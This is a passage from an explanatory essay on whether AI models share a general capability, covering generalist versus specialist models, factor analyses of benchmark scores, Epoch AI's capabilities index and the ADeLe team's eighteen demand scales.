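A learner that suits many domains may still lose to a specialist in each of them. Goldfeder and colleagues' main example is AlphaFold, which DeepMind designed and trained specifically to predict the shapes of proteins, and which greatly improved on earlier methods. They expect any system that also had to fold laundry to predict protein shapes less well, unless it kept the two skills separate internally.

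Their reason is negative transfer, which a program with one adjustable number can illustrate. Suppose the best setting is 2 for one task and 4 for another, and the error on each task is the square of the distance from its best setting. A program that learns both tasks settles on 3, with an error of 1 on each, while two programs that each learned one task would have no error. A program that stores both numbers and uses the right one for each task would also have no error. Some large models similarly route each input to a small part of the network.

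Goldfeder and colleagues regard routing as an admission that specialisation works best. That is a fair point about engineering, but a model with internal specialists is still one system. Whether it dominates another system depends on what the two can do, not on how each is organised inside.

General-purpose models have also overtaken specialised ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* that models trained only to predict web text came to outperform specialised programs at many language tasks. OpenAI reported another early case in its 2025 paper *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*. It had entered a model adapted for programming contests in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. Using strategies that engineers had designed by hand, the model finished in the 49th percentile, and it reached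 the gold-medal standard only under relaxed rules. OpenAI's later general-purpose model o3 reached that standard under the normal rules without hand-designed strategies.

Some prominent specialised models remain, such as OpenAI's Codex series for programming, but Epoch AI describes a field dominated by models that at least try to do everything. When Google released Gemini 3, for example, it published a table of nineteen diverse benchmarks on which the model had the best results so far.

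These cases are strong evidence that a system doesn't have to give up one field to succeed in another. They don't rule out an advantage from specialising, because none of them compares a generalist and a specialist with equal resources. o3 was a newer model than the one it beat, and a program designed for just one of Gemini 3's nineteen benchmarks might outperform Gemini 3 on that benchmark with the same resources. Goldfeder and colleagues accept Sutton's lesson but argue that a system with little built-in knowledge of proteins would still benefit from training only on proteins. AlphaFold is consistent with that argument but doesn't show how large the benefit is.

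### Factor analyses of benchmark scores

Researchers can look for a general factor in AI models, as psychologists do in people, when many models have taken the same benchmarks, or standard tests. In 2023 Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Kearns (2026) reports in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that comprehension was the largest of these and correlated with the other two at 0.51 and 0.43. In a larger analysis published in 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found a general factor and a smaller one for knowledge, reading and writing.

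Most later analyses have also found one dominant factor. They include Epoch AI's, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a small one in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, and the most detailed, by Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*

| Analysis | Models | Tests | Largest factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33% of shared variance |
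| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% of variance |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Drawn from 39 | About half of variance |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90% of variance |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% of variance |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% of variance |

Zhu counts the same model at two reasoning settings as two entries, and the methods differ enough that small gaps between the percentages mean little. Still, most of the percentages are higher than psychologists typically find in people.

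The number of factors found depends partly on the rule for deciding which ones to keep. Zhu cites a 2026 analysis of 60 models on 44 benchmarks that used a looser rule and kept eight factors. A stricter rule left only one in Zhu's own data.

### Newer models, bigger budgets and similar tests

A strong factor among AI models could simply reflect that newer models are better at most things. Suppose a sample contains equal numbers of models from three successive years. Within each year, two abilities are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1, but the average of each rises by 2 points a year. Across the whole sample, the two abilities correlate at 0.73.

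Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how different benchmarks rank the same models. The median correlation is 0.79 between benchmarks of the same type, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks of different types. Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates raises these figures. One of its measures covers models from 2019 to 2025, and models released that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

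Release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor, so Zhu subtracted the trend over time from every benchmark and repeated the analysis, using the variance that the tests share. The main factor's portion fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent. The size of the fall is very uncertain because there were only 96 entries, and the 95 per cent interval runs from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33. Exactly one factor still met the strict rule, so the difference between old and new models doesn't seem to fully explain the correlations.

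Kearns also adjusted an older set of scores for the improvement expected from larger models, and the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48. These adjustments also remove some real progress, since newer and larger models may be better partly because they have more of a general ability.

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds in which AI systems would get much the same scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability determines performance on tasks that look unrelated, so developers who improve it improve everything. In the "contingent" world, each ability has to be improved separately, but developers spend resources on all of them because customers want them all. As in the example of Ana, Ben, Cara and Dev, differences in total resources could then produce a general factor even if there were no general ability.

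After removing the main component, Epoch AI found a hint of the contingent world in the second one. Models that scored high on this second component were good at carrying out tasks on a computer, and relatively weak at vision and very hard mathematics. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness". The bottom five were all OpenAI models, including GPT-5. This pattern matches Anthropic's emphasis on coding and suggests that a developer's effort in one area doesn't automatically carry over to others.

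The component was only borderline statistically significant. Epoch AI considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence, though that isn't conclusive either, because training on one kind of task might still help with others.

The choice of tests could also strengthen the factor. The ADeLe Team, researchers developing an alternative to benchmark averages, compared the abilities 14 benchmarks were meant to measure with those their questions required. They found that nine of the benchmarks measured none of their intended abilities well. A mathematics test may also require careful reading, and a reading test may require logic. Scores on such tests would correlate even if the abilities were independent, as in Thomson's account of human scores.

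A good way to distinguish the two worlds would be to test models on an unusual task that no developer had trained them for. If the general factor predicted their scores, that would be evidence for the deep world. Epoch AI points out that outsiders can't easily run this test, because they don't know what the models saw in training. Benchmarks also get more attention when leading models do badly on them, which could make models look less general than they are.

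### A single index of capability

Epoch AI goes a step further and gives each model a single number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind its Epoch Capabilities Index. They assume that the expected score of model m on benchmark b is

score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. When C equals D, the expected score is 50 per cent. Estimated capability is 2.65 for GPT-5 and 1.60 for GPT-4. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and an α of 4, the formula predicts scores of 93 per cent for GPT-5 and 17 per cent for GPT-4.

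Because benchmarks and models share one scale, the method can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Ho and colleagues fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced seven more benchmarks for the index.

The evidence for a single ability is how well the formula fits, not the ranking it produces, because it would rank every pair of models even if their abilities had nothing in common. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounts for 81 per cent of the variation on average. Some of its errors follow a pattern. Claude models do better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves locating images, while Google's Gemini models tend to do the reverse. Ho and colleagues accept that no single number fully captures a model's capabilities.

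The order of scores on the scale means more than the distances between them. The zero point is arbitrary, because adding the same constant to every capability and difficulty changes nothing. The size of a unit is arbitrary too. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index with IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130, because the spacing comes from the statistical model.

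This affects forecasts of an intelligence explosion, which need more than an ordering. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, which is a straight line. They also related capability to a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given rate of success, measured by how long the task takes people:

time horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58).

By this formula, the same yearly gain of 0.55 units multiplies the time horizon by 7.6, so the time horizon grows exponentially. Both measures rank the models in the same order, and we can't tell from the data which one shows how fast intelligence itself is growing.

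### Eighteen scales instead of one

The ADeLe Team thinks factor analysis is the wrong tool for AI, because it can detect only abilities that vary within the population. If every model can spell, or if none can plan a journey, it will find no factor for spelling or planning. The population of models changes much faster than the human population, with a new generation arriving every few months.

A few underlying abilities can explain how models differ from one another even if each model's own abilities are "jagged", or very uneven. Suppose three models score 9, 6 and 3 on essays, and 3, 2 and 1 on reading clocks. One factor accounts for all the differences between them, yet each model scores three times as high on essays as on clocks. The team also says it is inconsistent to believe that models have only one to three underlying abilities and that their abilities are jagged, but this objection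 goes too far.

The team's alternative, set out in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), starts by rating questions on what they demand. The team described 18 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and understanding other minds. OpenAI's GPT-4o then rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks for each kind of demand, on a scale from 0 to 5 or more. Its ratings agreed closely with those of five people on a sample of the questions.

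A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, based on questions where no other demand is higher. For example, Meta's Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and got 62 per cent of the relevant questions right. Repeating the hardest questions 500 times would lower its average to below 40 per cent but leave its ability at 4.3. Unlike an average, the measure therefore does not depend on how many easy and hard questions a test contains.

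An ability profile can also explain results that seem to conflict. In the version of the paper that *Nature* published in 2026, a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1 scores 90.5 per cent on one test of mathematical reasoning and 13.3 per cent on another. The model's quantitative ability is 4.5. Typical questions on the first test require a level of about 2, while those on the second require 4 or 5. Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports that such profiles predict success or failure on new tasks with about 88 per cent accuracy for models such as GPT-4o.

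Among the 15 models that Zhou and colleagues tested, a model's knowledge depended mainly on its size. Models trained to reason step by step gained most in logic, mathematics, abstraction and understanding other minds. Newer models generally did better than older ones, but often not on every scale. All 15 date from 2025 or earlier, and the most recent models may follow a different pattern.

Each of the 18 scales gives a clear order, and a model's place on it doesn't depend on which other models took the test. But combining the scales into one still requires someone to choose weights. The researchers also chose the 18 demands and wrote the descriptions of each level, so another team might have divided up the same questions differently.

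Zhu tested how much information a single number loses by predicting each model's score on one benchmark from its scores on the other eleven. For four benchmarks meant to resemble paid work, a simple average of the other scores accounted for 77 per cent of the variation, and three factors accounted for 81 per cent. The three factors' advantage disappeared under another type of prediction method, although that method was less accurate overall. So for comparing current models, one number contains most of the information but probably not all of it.

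### People, puzzles and open-ended work

A single score works much less well when the comparison includes people as well as AI models. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, added groups of people to Epoch AI's data on models. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as Chollet's ARC and no better than chance on graduate-level science questions. Many models show the opposite pattern, and no single index can reproduce both.

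The lab therefore used four scales, for abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-answering tests. The four scales predicted missing scores much better than one scale did. By the end of August 2026, the best models were ahead of every human group in scientific knowledge, but human experts still led on puzzles.

The details are less certain, because the lab had only 6 per cent of the possible scores. It had to assume, for instance, that experts are at least as good as average people at everything. Even then, four of its ten runs placed the human groups differently from the other six. The best models ranked below the average person on puzzles in those four runs and above in the rest.

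Scores also depend on how researchers run the test. Ho and colleagues note that the results they took from outside sources generally don't use the same setup for every model. If a model scored 100 per cent on a set of puzzles with a setup adapted for it and 70 per cent with the standard one, a rival that scored 85 per cent with both would rank below it on the adapted setup and above it on the standard one. To rank them, we have to decide whether the setup is part of the agent, just as we had to decide whether to count a person and a chess program as one system.

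Models may also be better at tasks with answers that are easy to check than at open-ended ones, and benchmark scores may not show this unevenness. A computer can check a formal proof or test whether a program works, but a decision about which research question to pursue is much harder to score. Benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to score, so a general factor found in their results might not extend to open-ended tasks.

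In Zhu's results, the benchmarks that imitate paid work correlated with academic tests almost as strongly as with one another, and they didn't form a separate factor. This is some evidence that the correlation among academic tests extends part of the way to paid work. But Zhu leaves open whether high scores on these benchmarks predict how well a model would do the jobs they imitate.
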